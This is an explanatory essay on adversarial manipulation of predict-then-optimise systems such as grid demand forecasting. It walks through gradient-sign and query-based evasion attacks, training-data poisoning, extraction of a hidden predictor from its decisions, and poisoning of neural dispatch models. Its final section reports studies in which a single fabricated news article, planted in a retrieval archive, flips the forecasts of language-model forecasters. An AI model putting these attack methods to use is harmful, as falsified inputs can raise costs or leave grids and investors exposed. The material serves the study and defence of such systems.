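# Adversarial manipulation of predictors that feed an optimiser: how false inputs lead to damaging actions, and what limits the damage

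## Systems that predict first and optimise second

Many automated systems decide in two steps. A learned model, the predictor, estimates something not yet known, such as tomorrow's electricity demand, next week's prices or the path another car will take. A second procedure, the optimiser, then searches for the action that would be best if the estimate were right. Operations researchers call this predict-then-optimise, and *Decision-Focused Learning* (Liu, 2026) lists routing, inventory control, pricing, matching and healthcare operations among its uses. Adversarial manipulation of such a system means giving the predictor false data so that the optimiser, working as designed, picks an action that is expensive, unsafe or impossible to carry out.

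PJM Interconnection runs the electricity grid for more than 67 million people in 13 US states and the District of Columbia. PJM's *Load Forecasting* describes how its engineers use machine learning to predict demand from temperature, humidity, cloud, wind and the day of the week, and aim to be within 3% of actual use. In November 2025 the error on hourly peaks was 1.17%, according to RTO Insider's *PJM Operating Committee Briefs* (2025). A day ahead, PJM schedules the cheapest generators that can cover the forecast plus a reserve. If the forecast is too high, PJM keeps unnecessary plants on standby, and if it is too low, the grid can be short of reserves in an emergency.

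Demand forecasts depend heavily on weather data. On hot days, demand varies by about 2,600 megawatts for every degree Fahrenheit, according to slides from PJM (2023). A predictor that has learned this relation well will raise its forecast by some 5,200 megawatts if the temperature it receives is two degrees too high. That is over 3% of PJM's summer peak of roughly 154,000 megawatts. Learning the relation more accurately doesn't protect the predictor, because its forecast then follows a false temperature more closely.

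The two-step description leaves out features of PJM's real operation that reduce the effect of a bad forecast. PJM averages weather forecasts from three vendors, and its dispatchers correct the demand forecast by hand throughout their shifts. The day-ahead market clears on the demand that buyers bid, not on PJM's demand forecast. PJM does use that forecast for its own commitment of generators and for dispatch closer to delivery.

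### The pipeline in symbols

Mandi, Kotary and colleagues (2023), in *Decision-Focused Learning*, a survey that shares its short title with Liu's tutorial, write the two steps compactly. Let z stand for the inputs (weather, calendar), m for the predictor, c for the true value of the unknown quantity and ĉ for the prediction. Let f(x, c) be the cost of taking action x when the truth is c. Then:

ĉ = m(z)

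x*(ĉ) = the action x that minimises f(x, ĉ) while satisfying the constraints g(x, ĉ) ≤ 0

The optimiser never has access to c. The operator nevertheless pays f(x*(ĉ), c), the cost of the chosen action in the world as it turns out to be. Subtracting the cost of the best action available gives the regret:

regret = f(x*(ĉ), c) − f(x*(c), c)

For a grid operator, this is the extra money spent beyond what somebody who had known the demand in advance would have spent. The operator can't compute it when acting, but can compute the anticipated cost, f(x*(ĉ), ĉ), which may look fine. Kurtz and van Parys (2026), in *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization*, recall an old observation from robust optimisation that the true cost can far exceed the anticipated one even when the prediction is very close to the truth. They add that modern machine learning usually provides no useful bound on the prediction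 error.

A larger forecast error can also lead to less regret. Mandi and colleagues give an example with two items, worth 2.5 and 3, of which a buyer may take only one. Predictions of 1.5 and 3 have a squared error of 1, and the buyer still takes the second item and loses nothing. Predictions of 2.5 and 2 have the same squared error, but the buyer takes the first item and loses 0.5. Predictions of 0.5 and 3 have a squared error of 4 but cause no regret. An attacker who aimed only to increase the forecast error might therefore cause the buyer no loss.

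### Where the prediction enters

How much damage a false prediction can do depends on where it sits in the optimiser's problem.

Prices usually appear in the objective, the function f. A false price can make the operator choose a costly plan, but the operator can still carry out that plan because the constraints don't depend on the price. This case is also the easiest to analyse. Liu explains that when the cost is linear in c, the optimiser needs only one number, the average value of c given the inputs.

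Demand usually appears in the constraints, because generation has to cover it. A plan that satisfies the constraints under ĉ may then violate them under c. Even without manipulation, the average can be the wrong thing to predict. Liu gives the example of a shop that orders stock before it knows the demand. If a unit costs 1 to order and a lost sale costs 10, the best order is large enough to cover demand nine times out of ten, so it is well above average demand whenever demand varies much. Mandi and colleagues set aside predictions that enter the constraints, as does almost all the work they survey, because regret has no clear meaning for an infeasible plan unless the model includes a corrective step and its cost. Much of the theory of regret therefore covers false prices better than false demand, which limits its use for power grids.

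The prediction can also be an estimate of the system's own state, such as a vehicle's position or the charge in a battery. Li, Topcu and Chinchali (2022), in *Adversarial Examples for Model-Based Control*, use a model that shows how this differs from a false forecast. The state at the next step is

x_(t+1) = A x_t + B u_t + C S_t

where u is the control action, S is an outside series such as electricity demand, and A, B and C are fixed matrices. (In this formula, by the convention of control theory, x is the state and u the action.) Their attacker falsifies S, while the controller knows its own state perfectly. Suppose instead that the controller has its starting state wrong by an amount e. Its plan is then wrong by A^t e after t steps, before any error in the forecast. If the matrix A makes deviations grow, a small mistake about the present becomes a large one about the near future.

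### Two ways to train the predictor

In two-stage training, engineers fit the predictor first and connect it to the optimiser afterwards. They collect past inputs z and outcomes c, then choose the parameters of the model m to make the squared error ‖m(z) − c‖² small on average. The fitting doesn't take into account how the forecasts will be used. *Deep Learning for Sequential Decision Making under Uncertainty* (2026) describes predict-then-optimise as still the dominant approach in many applications. Much of its appeal is its modularity, which lets a forecasting team and a scheduling team work separately. Liu illustrates the risk with a driver who chooses between a road that always costs 1 and a road whose cost depends on conditions x. The least-squares line fits the observed costs well but puts the switching point at x = 4, while a line with a much worse fit puts it near x = 1, where it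 should be. A driver who relies on the least-squares line therefore takes the wrong road whenever x is between about 1 and 4.

Decision-focused learning trains the predictor on regret itself. For each training example, the procedure makes a forecast, solves the optimisation problem, computes the regret and adjusts the model's parameters ω to reduce it. By the chain rule, the adjustment requires

d(regret)/dω = d(regret)/dx* · dx*/dĉ · dĉ/dω

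and the middle factor causes the trouble. In a linear program, where the cost and the constraints are all linear, the optimum lies at a corner of the permitted region. A small change in ĉ usually leaves it there and occasionally makes it jump to another corner, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere. Researchers get around this with smooth approximations, and they pay for it by solving an optimisation problem for every example in every pass through the data. Liu expects the method to help most when the model is too simple to capture the truth. When the model can capture it, two-stage training learns more efficiently from the same data.

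### What the attacker can touch, know and want

The US standards agency NIST sorts attacks by when they happen. In the terms of NIST (2025), an evasion attack alters the inputs of a model after training, and a poisoning attack alters the data from which the model learns. In the grid case, a false temperature in tomorrow's weather feed would be evasion, and false entries in the archive of past weather and demand would be poisoning. An evasion attacker who wants to do as much damage as possible solves this problem:

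choose δ to maximise f(x*(m(z + δ)), c), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here δ is the change to the inputs and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change that the attacker may make.

Poisoning is harder to compute because the false records affect the action only through training. The attacker must work out how the records will change the trained predictor, and how the resulting forecasts will change the operator's decision. *An Exploration of Poisoning Attacks on Data-Based Decision Making* (Kinsey and colleagues, 2023) studies this for both two-stage and decision-focused systems, in settings where the predictor learns from an adversary's past behaviour. Such an adversary can poison the training data by changing how it behaves, without access to a database.

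An attacker can also manipulate a predictor while it is forecasting. *Optimal Attack against Autoregressive Models by Manipulating the Environment* (Chen and Zhu, 2019) considers a model that predicts a series from its own recent values, and an attacker who changes the environment that the model observes. The attacker steers the forecasts along a chosen path with as little effort as possible. Every reading is true, so checking whether the data was altered in transit would not reveal the attack.

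Researchers call an attack white-box if the attacker knows the model's internal parameters and black-box if not. These terms are a bit ambiguous for a two-part system, because an attacker might know the optimiser well but not the predictor. Li and colleagues' attack is white-box with respect to the optimiser. It alters the forecast directly, and in its simplest version the best direction for the change depends on the controller's dynamics and costs but not on the actual demand or the battery's charge. By contrast, *DTP-Attack* (2026), which targets models that predict the paths of road users, uses only yes-or-no answers about whether an attempt has met the attacker's criterion. *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection* (2018) calls full knowledge unrealistic in practice but assumes it anyway to estimate the worst case. That estimate is useful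 for testing a defence, though it is a poor guide to how often attacks will succeed.

Attackers also differ in their aims. In *Vulnerabilities of Power System Operations to Load Forecasting Data Injection Attacks* (2019), the attacker falsifies day-ahead demand forecasts to make the later real-time dispatch as expensive as possible. The damage also depends on the direction of the error. According to *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks* (2019), inflated forecasts normally raise costs, while forecasts that understate peaks may force the operator to cut off customers.

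Attackers may also aim to put the system in an unsafe state. Li and colleagues construct attacks that push a battery controller towards its power or energy limits, and note that an attack can leave the controller with no feasible action. In their simulations, attacks that targeted these limits raised costs much less than attacks designed to raise costs, so an operator who monitors only costs might miss them.

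An attacker may be seeking private gain rather than trying to maximise anyone's regret. *Manipulating Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues, 2018) tests poisoning on data from loan assessment, health care and real estate, where a shifted prediction could be worth money to somebody. In a hypothetical case, a power plant owner who wanted the plant on the schedule would need only a small change in the plan and would prefer the total bill to look ordinary.

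The budget ε represents the attacker's wish to stay unnoticed. Li and colleagues justify theirs by saying that the false series should be similar enough to the real one that neither a person nor an automated detector can tell them apart. They measure the change by its Euclidean length, and in one experiment allow a length of 20 over 120 hourly values. Within that limit, an attacker could shift a single hour by 20 units or every hour by about 1.8, and these changes would look very different on a control-room screen. Their attack on the controller's largest single action changes only a short stretch of the series, while their attack on its total activity changes almost every hour. Strictly, an attack is stealthy if it doesn't raise the rate of alarms above its normal level, and staying within a budget establishes this only if someone has run the detector on the altered data.

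### An attack without a wrong label

Most early research on adversarial inputs concerned classifiers, where a successful attack is easy to recognise because the model gives the wrong label, such as labelling a stop sign as a speed limit sign. Success is harder to define for a forecast. *On the Robustness of Decision-Focused Learning* (Farhat, 2023) points out that a small change to the input should leave a classifier's answer the same but should change a forecast a little, and the forecast itself doesn't show how much change is too much. Attack methods therefore need some adapting. The experiments on weather forecasting models in *FABLE* (2025) adapt several older attacks by giving them a target forecast and measuring the remaining distance to it.

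In a predict-then-optimise system, the regret of the action is a better measure of an attack's damage than the forecast error. Farhat compared the two measures by testing two attacks on ten decision-focused methods, with a two-stage model as the baseline. One attack changed the inputs in the direction that most increased the forecast error, and the other in the direction that most increased the regret. On a knapsack problem built from Irish electricity market data, the models with the lowest regret before any attack were the most robust to the attack on forecast error and the least robust to the attack on regret. On a portfolio problem and a shortest-path problem, neither attack did much damage to most models.

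Farhat's explanation is that the knapsack models made good decisions from forecasts far from the true values, which left them vulnerable, while the forecasts on the other two problems were close to the true values. This is plausible, but the evidence is limited. Both attacks took a single step, so an attack with more steps might work better. The two-stage model was also never tested against the attack on regret, because that attack uses the smooth approximation from decision-focused training, which a two-stage model doesn't have. The experiment therefore can't show which kind of training is safer, though it suggests that a test based on forecast error alone can rank models in the wrong order.

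## How an attacker moves the prediction

To move a forecast, an attacker must first get false data to the predictor. For electricity demand, *Vulnerabilities of Power System Operations to Load Forecasting Data Injection Attacks* identifies the weather feed as the easiest route. Grid operators keep their trained models private, but they get temperatures from outside services, which the researchers expect to be easier to falsify than the operators' own grid measurements. PJM limits the effect by averaging three weather forecasts. If it weights them equally, an error of two degrees in one feed would shift the average by two thirds of a degree and the demand forecast by about 1,700 megawatts, a third of the error if PJM relied on the false feed alone.

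Some predictors also learn from data that outsiders supply. Jagielski and colleagues give the example of systems that detect security threats and retrain on reports from online platforms such as VirusTotal, where attackers can submit reports too. They argue that poisoning is becoming easier because many models now need regular retraining on new data.

An attacker can also tamper with the sensor itself. Somebody apparently did this in April 2026 at Charles de Gaulle airport, where a weather station measures the daily Paris temperature that customers of the betting site Polymarket were betting on. DL News reports that the recorded temperature jumped and quickly fell back on the evenings of 6 and 15 April, and that a handful of new Polymarket accounts won large bets on those days. According to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026), technicians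 from the national weather service, Météo-France, inspected the station before the service filed a complaint with the airport police. Météo-France said it had "physical findings regarding one of our instruments" as well as suspicious data. Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*, report that a French weather association suspects a betting scam.

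When Michigan Public (2026) covered the case in late April, the authorities were still investigating and nobody had publicly established the method. The popular explanations, a lighter or a battery-powered hairdryer, came from online forums. If the complaint is right, somebody was willing to tamper with a public weather instrument for money. The case is weaker evidence about forecasting, because the readings decided bets and the coverage mentions no forecast or automated schedule that relied on them. The evidence that false inputs can steer a forecast, and then a decision, comes from simulations and stored datasets, not from a confirmed attack on a working system.

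### Following the gradient

Suppose the attacker can alter the inputs and knows the model's parameters. The attacker still has to work out which way to push each input. The gradient of the forecast, written ∇m(z), gives a slope for each input, meaning how fast the forecast rises as that input rises. The gradient-sign method uses only the signs of these slopes. To raise the forecast, the attacker raises every input that has a positive slope by ε and lowers every input that has a negative slope by ε:

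z′ = z + ε · sign(∇m(z))

Suppose the predictor is linear and the attacker can change each input by at most ε. The attacker moves the prediction furthest by changing every input by the full ε, in whichever direction pushes the prediction the way they want, because every input then makes its largest possible contribution.

Most predictors aren't linear, so the slopes change as the inputs move. Take an invented demand model with two inputs, where z₁ is how far the temperature is above normal and z₂ is how far the wind speed is above normal, both in scaled units:

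m(z) = 100 + 4z₁ + z₂ − 3z₁z₂ gigawatts

In this model, wind slightly raises demand at normal temperatures and lowers it on hot days. Suppose the true weather is normal, so both inputs are 0 and the forecast is 100, and ε is 1. The slopes are 4 for temperature and 1 for wind, so a single gradient-sign step raises both inputs to 1, but the forecast rises only to 102. The step raises the wind input because wind increases demand at normal temperatures, but at the new, higher temperature, more wind lowers the forecast.

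The iterated attack takes smaller steps and recalculates the slopes after each one. If a step pushes an input past its limit, the attacker clips it, which means setting it back to the limit. With steps of 0.5, the attack goes as follows:

| Step | Slopes before the step (temperature, wind) | Inputs after the step and clipping | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 101.75 |
| 2 | 2.5, −0.5 | 1, 0 | 104 |
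| 3 | 4, −2 | 1, −0.5 | 105 |
| 4 | 5.5, −2 | 1, −1 | 106 |

The final forecast of 106 is the highest that the budget allows, and the gain is three times that of the single step.

*Vulnerabilities of Power System Operations to Load Forecasting Data Injection Attacks* describes an attack on demand forecasts that works in the same way, with a recurrent neural network (a network that processes a series step by step) as the predictor. The attacker chooses in advance whether to push the forecast up or down. When the attacker has full knowledge of the model, the objective includes a penalty that grows without limit as the change approaches ε, which keeps the search inside the budget. A neural network's forecast can have many local peaks, so the search may settle on one that isn't the highest. The researchers accept this because an imperfect attack can still move the forecast a long way. If a defender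 runs such an attack as a test, the damage it finds is therefore a minimum.

### When the attacker can't see the model

An attacker who doesn't know the parameters can estimate the slopes by trial. The attacker submits the inputs twice, with input k slightly raised and then slightly lowered, and compares the forecasts:

slope for input k ≈ [m(z + δe_k) − m(z − δe_k)] / 2δ

Here δ is a small number and e_k is a list of zeros with a 1 in position k. In the invented model, raising and lowering the temperature by 0.1 gives forecasts of 100.4 and 99.6. Dividing the difference of 0.8 by 0.2 gives the correct slope of 4. The estimates can be rough, since the attack uses only their signs. But if the forecasting service rounded to the nearest gigawatt, both forecasts would be 100, and the attacker would have to try larger changes.

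Each step of the attack takes two queries per input, so attacking a forecaster that uses 24 hourly temperatures from five weather stations would take 240 queries per step and 2,400 for ten steps. *Vulnerabilities of Power System Operations* points to methods from research on image classifiers that might reduce the number.

The researchers assume that an attacker can make these queries. They defend this in a footnote by mentioning companies that sell forecasting as a service, such as SAS and Itron. Customers can query some forecasting products, but that doesn't show that an outsider can query the model a grid operator has trained on its own records, with any temperatures the outsider likes. Forecasts that an operator publishes are much less useful to an attacker, because the attacker didn't choose the inputs behind them. The study also assumes that the attacker knows which type of model the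 operator uses. Its results are best read as showing what an attacker with generous access could do.

An attacker who can't query the real system can train a substitute model on similar data, design an attack against it and use that attack on the real system. This depends on transfer, meaning that an attack designed for one model also works on another. Jagielski and colleagues tested transfer for poisoning attacks on linear regression. Their attacker knew the input variables and the learning algorithm but had to design the false records with a substitute dataset. In nine of twelve comparisons, the resulting squared error was within 12% of the error from an attack designed with the real training data. The largest differences were on house prices, where one transferred attack caused less than half the error of its counterpart designed with the real data and another caused almost 1.8 times as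 much. Transfer worked well overall, but this attacker knew more than an outsider usually would about a commercial forecaster.

### Changing only a few inputs

In *Vulnerabilities of Power System Operations*, the budget ε may cap the largest change to any input, the average change, or the number of inputs that the attacker alters. A cap on the number of inputs leads to a sparse attack, which changes only a few influential inputs. A simple way to choose them is to multiply each input's slope by the change allowed and keep the inputs with the largest results.

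In the invented model, an attacker who could alter only one input would choose the temperature. Raising it adds 4 gigawatts to the forecast, out of a possible 6 with both inputs, while raising the wind alone adds only 1. An attacker who could then alter a second input would need to recalculate the slopes, because at the higher temperature they would lower the wind instead, which adds 2 gigawatts. Choosing the inputs one at a time accounts for this change, but doesn't guarantee the best combination. The same study uses this kind of greedy method at a larger scale to select which local demand forecasts to falsify across a power network. For that, the attacker also needs to know how the network is connected.

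Sparse attacks match the Paris case better than attacks that adjust every input a little. Someone with access to one thermometer can alter one series of readings, whether or not it is the most influential. The damage then depends on how heavily the predictor relies on that thermometer.

### Copying the predictor from its decisions

Many systems don't reveal their predictions. A video app, for instance, shows recommendations but not the predicted chance that the user will click on each one. *Preventing Model Extraction in Contextual Linear Optimization* (Elmachtoub, Lin and Liu, 2026) investigates whether an attacker who sees only the decisions can reconstruct the hidden predictor. The system in the paper takes inputs z, predicts the cost of each option with a linear model, ĉ = Pz, and solves a linear program to reach a decision. The attacker knows that the model is linear, can submit any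 inputs, and wants to find the matrix P.

An attacker learns little from a single decision, because a wide range of predicted costs leads to the same one. The attacker learns much more by finding inputs at which the decision switches. At such a point, two decisions tie for the lowest predicted cost, which gives the attacker an equation for the predicted costs. With enough equations, the attacker can recover P up to an overall scale, which doesn't matter because doubling every cost doesn't change which decision has the lowest cost.

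Whether this works depends on the constraints. If the system can accept or reject each item independently, it accepts every item whose predicted cost is negative, so the attacker can learn only the sign of each predicted cost from its decisions. Multiplying all the predictions for one item by ten would change no decision, so the attacker can't tell how large they are compared with the predictions for other items. If the items have to share a budget, the system must compare them, and its decisions also reveal the relative sizes of the predictions. Elmachtoub and colleagues prove that, with such a budget, any linear model that reproduces all the system's decisions must equal P up to scale, and that this is not true when the items are independent.

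The attack builds a copy of the predictor in rounds. The attacker fits a matrix that makes every decision seen so far optimal, then looks for inputs at which several decisions are nearly tied under this copy. The attacker submits inputs close to these and refits the copy using the resulting decisions. Borderline inputs are informative because any error in the copy will show up at one or more of them. In simulations, the method brought the median error close to zero in every setting tested. Choosing cost directions at random worked about as well when the model had few inputs, but was much less accurate after three rounds when the model had 15 or 20.

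The proposed defence sometimes deliberately returns a slightly worse decision. For each query, the system finds the best decision and checks whether the predicted costs are within a small angle r of costs that would favour a neighbouring decision. If they are, it picks at random between the best decision and any such neighbours; otherwise, it returns the best decision. It stores each random choice and repeats it whenever the same set of candidates comes up, so the attacker gains nothing by asking again.

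Elmachtoub and colleagues prove a limit on what this costs:

expected regret ≤ L · r · (average length of the predicted cost vector)

L is the greatest distance between any two corners of the permitted region. In one experiment with five items, r was 0.0015 radians and L could be at most about 2.24, the square root of 5. The expected regret was therefore at most about 0.34% of the average length of the cost vector. This regret is measured against the predicted costs, so the bound doesn't cover losses caused by wrong predictions.

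The protection is partial. With this value of r, three versions of the attack still had a larger median error after 3,000 queries than against an undefended system, but their errors were falling with more queries. In a test on video recommendations, where the system could choose up to three of five video types, the defence weakened the attack that relied on borderline queries more than a simpler one, which makes sense because the defence falsifies the answers that the borderline attack depends on. The theoretical guarantee applies to attackers who assume that every answer is optimal. An attacker who knew about the defence might give less weight to borderline answers, a case that Elmachtoub and colleagues leave to future work.

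They present extraction mainly as a way to copy a service without paying for it, or as a step towards attacks on users' privacy. An accurate copy would also make a good substitute model for someone planning to falsify the inputs. The attacker no longer needs to see any forecasts, but must submit many inputs of their own choosing. An online recommendation service might permit that, but a grid operator that draws up one schedule a day from real weather gives an outsider far fewer chances.

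### Poisoning the training data

A poisoning attack contains one optimisation problem inside another. Jagielski and colleagues write it roughly as:

choose the false records D_p to maximise W(ω*), where ω* minimises L(D ∪ D_p, ω)

The inner problem is ordinary training. The model's owner combines the genuine records D with the false records D_p and chooses the parameters ω that minimise the training loss L. In the outer problem, the attacker tries to give the trained model a high error W on clean data.

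Some false records do more damage than others because they have more leverage on the fitted line. Suppose a model predicts demand as a slope times the temperature above some threshold, and the genuine (temperature, demand) records are (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 6), with temperature measured from the threshold. Least squares gives a slope of 2. Adding the false record (1, 0) lowers the slope to 28/15, or about 1.87, while adding (3, 0) instead lowers it to 28/23, or about 1.22. Both false records have zero demand, but the second has much more leverage because its temperature is higher.

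For larger problems, the attacker can use gradients again. Training stops at parameters where the slope of the training loss is zero. If the attacker changes a false record slightly, the parameters have to shift to bring the slope back to zero, and the attacker can find that shift by solving a set of linear equations. The attacker then adjusts the record in the direction that increases the error on clean data. For linear regression the equations can be exact, while neural networks require approximations. Jagielski and colleagues got better results by adjusting both the inputs and the recorded outcome of each false record. Earlier attacks on classifiers had kept the outcome fixed.

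They also designed a faster attack. It draws random records with the same averages and correlations as the genuine data, rounds their inputs to the extremes of the permitted range, and sets each outcome to whichever extreme does more damage. On the house price data, this took about a tenth of a second, compared with more than five minutes for the optimised attack. The faster attack was usually somewhat less effective, but it required far less knowledge of the training process.

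In the worst case, the optimised attack multiplied the model's squared error by more than 150. One test used records from patients who took warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. When false records made up 20% of the training data, the predicted dose changed by at least 139% for half of the patients under one common regression method. With 8% false records, or roughly 40 alongside some 470 genuine ones, the predicted dose still changed by about 75% for half of the patients. This example has no optimiser, but the damage is easy to interpret because the prediction is itself the recommended action. The attacks did less damage on loan data, where a straight line already fitted the genuine records poorly.

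### Poisoning aimed at the decision

When an optimiser uses the forecasts, an attacker can design false records to change the decision directly. Kinsey (2024), in *Limitations of Data-Based Decision Making*, gives a detailed account of this attack in a chapter adapted from *An Exploration of Poisoning Attacks on Data-Based Decision Making*. The attacker may alter the inputs of every training record within fixed limits and wants to spoil the decision for a chosen future case. The optimiser adds a third level to the problem. With δ for the changes to the training records, the chain rule from decision-focused training gains a fourth factor, dω/dδ:

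d(damage)/dδ = d(damage)/dx* · dx*/dĉ · dĉ/dω · dω/dδ

Kinsey considers smooth convex problems, where the conditions that define the optimum also determine dx*/dĉ, the response of the action to the forecast. The new factor measures how the trained parameters respond to the false records. The attacker calculates it by simulating the whole training run and tracking how the changes to the records affect every step.

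This is manageable for a two-stage model, but with decision-focused training the attacker must differentiate through the optimiser's solution for every record at every step, and then differentiate again. Kinsey found that numerical errors built up and that the search often got stuck on weak attacks.

Kinsey compared the attacks using artificial datasets of 250 and 750 records. False records designed against a two-stage model worked well on that model and also damaged a decision-focused model. False records designed directly against the decision-focused model worked only sometimes. Kinsey also adapted MetaPoison, whose attacks on image classifiers had transferred well to other models, to target a simple network that maps inputs straight to actions. The attack barely affected that network and had no consistent effect on the other two models.

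The pattern was less clear on a portfolio problem with 50 stocks. Attacks transferred from the two-stage model often worked but were inconsistent, while direct attacks on the decision-focused model did more damage on average. Kinsey attributes most of the extra damage to the decision-focused model having performed better before the attack, so its performance could fall further.

Larger budgets often produced weaker attacks in these tests. An attacker with a larger budget can use the same false records as one with a smaller budget, so a perfect search would never do worse. The weak results therefore show that the search failed, and they are poor evidence that decision-focused training is safe. An attacker could also avoid the difficult calculation by designing the false records against a two-stage model and relying on them to work against the decision-focused model too. Each result is an average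 over only five random starts, so small differences don't mean much.

*Steering Bayesian Inference and Decisions through Data Poisoning* (2026) describes a simpler way to specify the attack. It concerns decision-makers who use data to form a probability distribution over unknown quantities and then choose the action with the highest expected utility. An attacker who wants them to choose action A only needs the false distribution to give A a higher expected utility than every other action, and doesn't have to specify the whole distribution.

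To leave room for error, the attacker aims for every alternative to fall short of A by a margin γ. If the combined distance from these targets is less than γ, no alternative can match A, and the decision-maker chooses A. With four possible actions, the attacker has to control only three averages, however complicated the distribution is. This suits an attacker with a private interest in one outcome, who may not care how wrong the model's other predictions are.

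### Poisoning a network that replaces the optimiser

Some engineers want to replace the optimiser with a neural network as well. Grid operators often have to decide every 15 minutes which generators to run and at what output. A network trained on past solutions can map demand to a generation plan much faster than a conventional solver. In *Impact of Data Poisoning Attacks on Feasibility and Optimality*, Agah, Li and Mohammadi (2025) poisoned three such networks. Researchers commonly generate the training examples with a program called MATPOWER and then transfer them to other software. Agah and colleagues point out that an attacker could alter the data during this transfer.

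The three networks handle the grid's physical limits differently. The penalty method adds a penalty to the training loss whenever a plan breaks a limit, which discourages violations but doesn't rule them out. DC3 calculates part of the plan from the equations the grid must satisfy, then takes a fixed number of correction steps towards the permitted region. LOOP-LC maps the network's output so that it always falls inside the permitted region.

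The attacker changed the demand figures in the training data in the direction that most increased the network's error. A clipping rule kept every altered value x′ within 75% of the original value x:

x − 0.75|x| ≤ x′ ≤ x + 0.75|x|

The results below are averages. The optimality gap is the difference between the plan's value and the best achievable value, as a share of the best value. The feasibility gap is the distance between the plan and the nearest plan that satisfies all the limits.

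| Network | Optimality gap before → after | Feasibility gap before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty method | 11% → 220% | 0.06 → 30.0 |
| DC3 | 1.7% → 277% | 0.10 → 33.3 |
| LOOP-LC | 3.8% → 11% | 0 → 0 |

DC3 was the most accurate network before the attack and had the largest gaps after it. More correction steps might have brought its plans closer to the permitted region, but would have slowed its answers. LOOP-LC never broke a limit because it enforces the limits with a fixed calculation instead of learning them from the poisoned examples. Its optimality gap still almost tripled, so its plans cost more than necessary even though they were guaranteed to be feasible.

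These figures describe a severe attack. A limit of 75% allows a demand of 100 megawatts to appear as anything from 25 to 175. An operator who compared the records with actual demand would probably notice such changes, although Agah and colleagues judged them hard to notice because most values in their dataset were very small. The attacker also knew the data and had a rough idea of the network's design. The experiment used only 200 examples from one test grid. The contrast between LOOP-LC and the other networks is more informative than the exact size of the gaps.

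LOOP-LC's guarantee also depends on the demand figure it receives in operation, which was true in this experiment because the attacker falsified only the training data. If an attacker also falsified the current demand, LOOP-LC's plan would satisfy every limit for the false demand but could still leave the real grid short of power.

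## Fabricated news and forecasters built on language models

Some newer predictors use a large language model to read news articles and estimate a quantity, such as next week's return on a stock, or the probability of an event, such as an election result. An attacker usually needs gradients or many queries to work out how to change a numerical input, but can mislead these predictors by publishing a false story.

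Forecasters built on language models have become good enough for people to act on. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares them with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, on a shared set of questions called ForecastBench. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts in this comparison date from 2024.

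### From a question to a probability

Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, use a typical pipeline with five steps:

1. The model receives a question, such as whether the cryptocurrency company Tether will be insolvent in 2025, and writes five search queries.
2. A search program returns the 20 articles in a news archive that are closest in meaning to the queries and the question.
3. The model rates each article's relevance from 1 to 6, and the system keeps up to ten articles with a rating of at least 4.
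4. The model summarises each of these articles in a few bullet points.
5. The model reads the summaries, writes out reasons for and against the event, and gives a probability. It does this five times with some randomness, and the system reports the median.

A false article enters at step 2. News archives collect text from press-release services, content farms and thousands of small sites, so an attacker can publish through one of these sources without access to the model or its queries. This is an evasion attack, although researchers often call it poisoning because the attacker adds text to an archive. Step 3 offers little protection because it checks whether an article is relevant, not whether it is true. Lu and Zhang's fabricated articles had an average rating of 5.8, against 3.4 for genuine ones, probably because a model had written them for the question.

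*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger system from the investment firm Bridgewater. Several agents running the same language model search independently and choose new queries based on what they have already read. A supervisor model then looks for disagreements between their forecasts and runs further searches. A final formula pushes the probability away from 50%, because language models tend to be too cautious.

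Switching the search off would make the forecasts less accurate. Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), so lower is better. On questions from prediction markets, where people bet on events, searching improved the score from 0.116 to 0.085.

### One false article

Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, measured how far a single false article can move such forecasts. (Stadie also co-wrote *AIA Forecaster*.) They tested five recent models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, on 183 questions about stocks and 308 prediction-market questions about sports, politics and the economy. For each question, they set the direction in which the attacker wanted to move the forecast, and a separate language model wrote a news report of an invented event that favoured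 that direction. The reports contained no instructions to the forecasting model.

In the first test, the researchers placed the false article at the top of the five passages that the model read. When the model's original forecast was the opposite of what the attacker wanted, the model switched in 82% of cases on stocks and 74% on prediction-market questions. The rate was 88% for politics and 51% for sports. Some switching is random, since 17% of the opposing stock forecasts also switched when the researchers reran the questions without a false article.

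They also put a genuine article, which the system hadn't retrieved, in the false article's position. The genuine article changed the decision (up, down or too small to act on) in 22% of stock forecasts, compared with 64% for the false one. On prediction-market questions, the figures were 17% and 52%. The invented event therefore had a much larger effect than adding another document did. The genuine articles may have reported less important events, so the gap doesn't show that the models give more weight to false news than to true news. In one example, a system changed its five-day forecast for Disney shares from a 1.4% rise to a 2.4% fall after finding a false report of a $2.5 billion fine, though a real fine of that size ought to lower the forecast too.

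The models can't check whether the event happened. When shown one passage at a time and asked whether it was fabricated, four models flagged 98% of the fabricated passages but also 46% of the genuine ones.

Zhang and Stadie then rebuilt the AIA Forecaster and a system from xAI from their published descriptions, and let both run their own searches. On 60 stock questions, the rebuilt systems found the false article in 88% and 90% of runs, against 17% for a system that searched once. They searched many times, so at least one search was likely to find it. Each agent also read about 22 passages instead of five, which diluted the article's effect. Overall, the false article reversed 33% of the AIA Forecaster's opposing forecasts on stocks and 63% on politics, compared with 41% and 74% for the xAI design.

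The archives in these tests held only about 3,000 to 4,500 passages each. A search of the open web might find a false article less often because many more pages compete with it. Zhang and Stadie didn't test this, since they would have had to publish fake financial news.

In 29% of attacked runs, the AIA supervisor's written reasoning mentioned that only one report supported the event or that the event was missing from other coverage. These caveats rarely affected the result, because the supervisor's forecast replaces the agents' average only when its confidence is high, which happened in 10 of 300 runs.

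### Two false articles that disagree

An attacker might instead want to make a forecast too uncertain to use. Zhang and Stadie tried to do this with pairs of fabricated articles that pointed in opposite directions. But on 41 stock questions, the share of forecasts too small to act on fell from 68% without the articles to 31% with both, about the same as with one article. The forecasts followed the attacker's main article in 86% of cases when it appeared alone and in 44% when the opposing article appeared below it.

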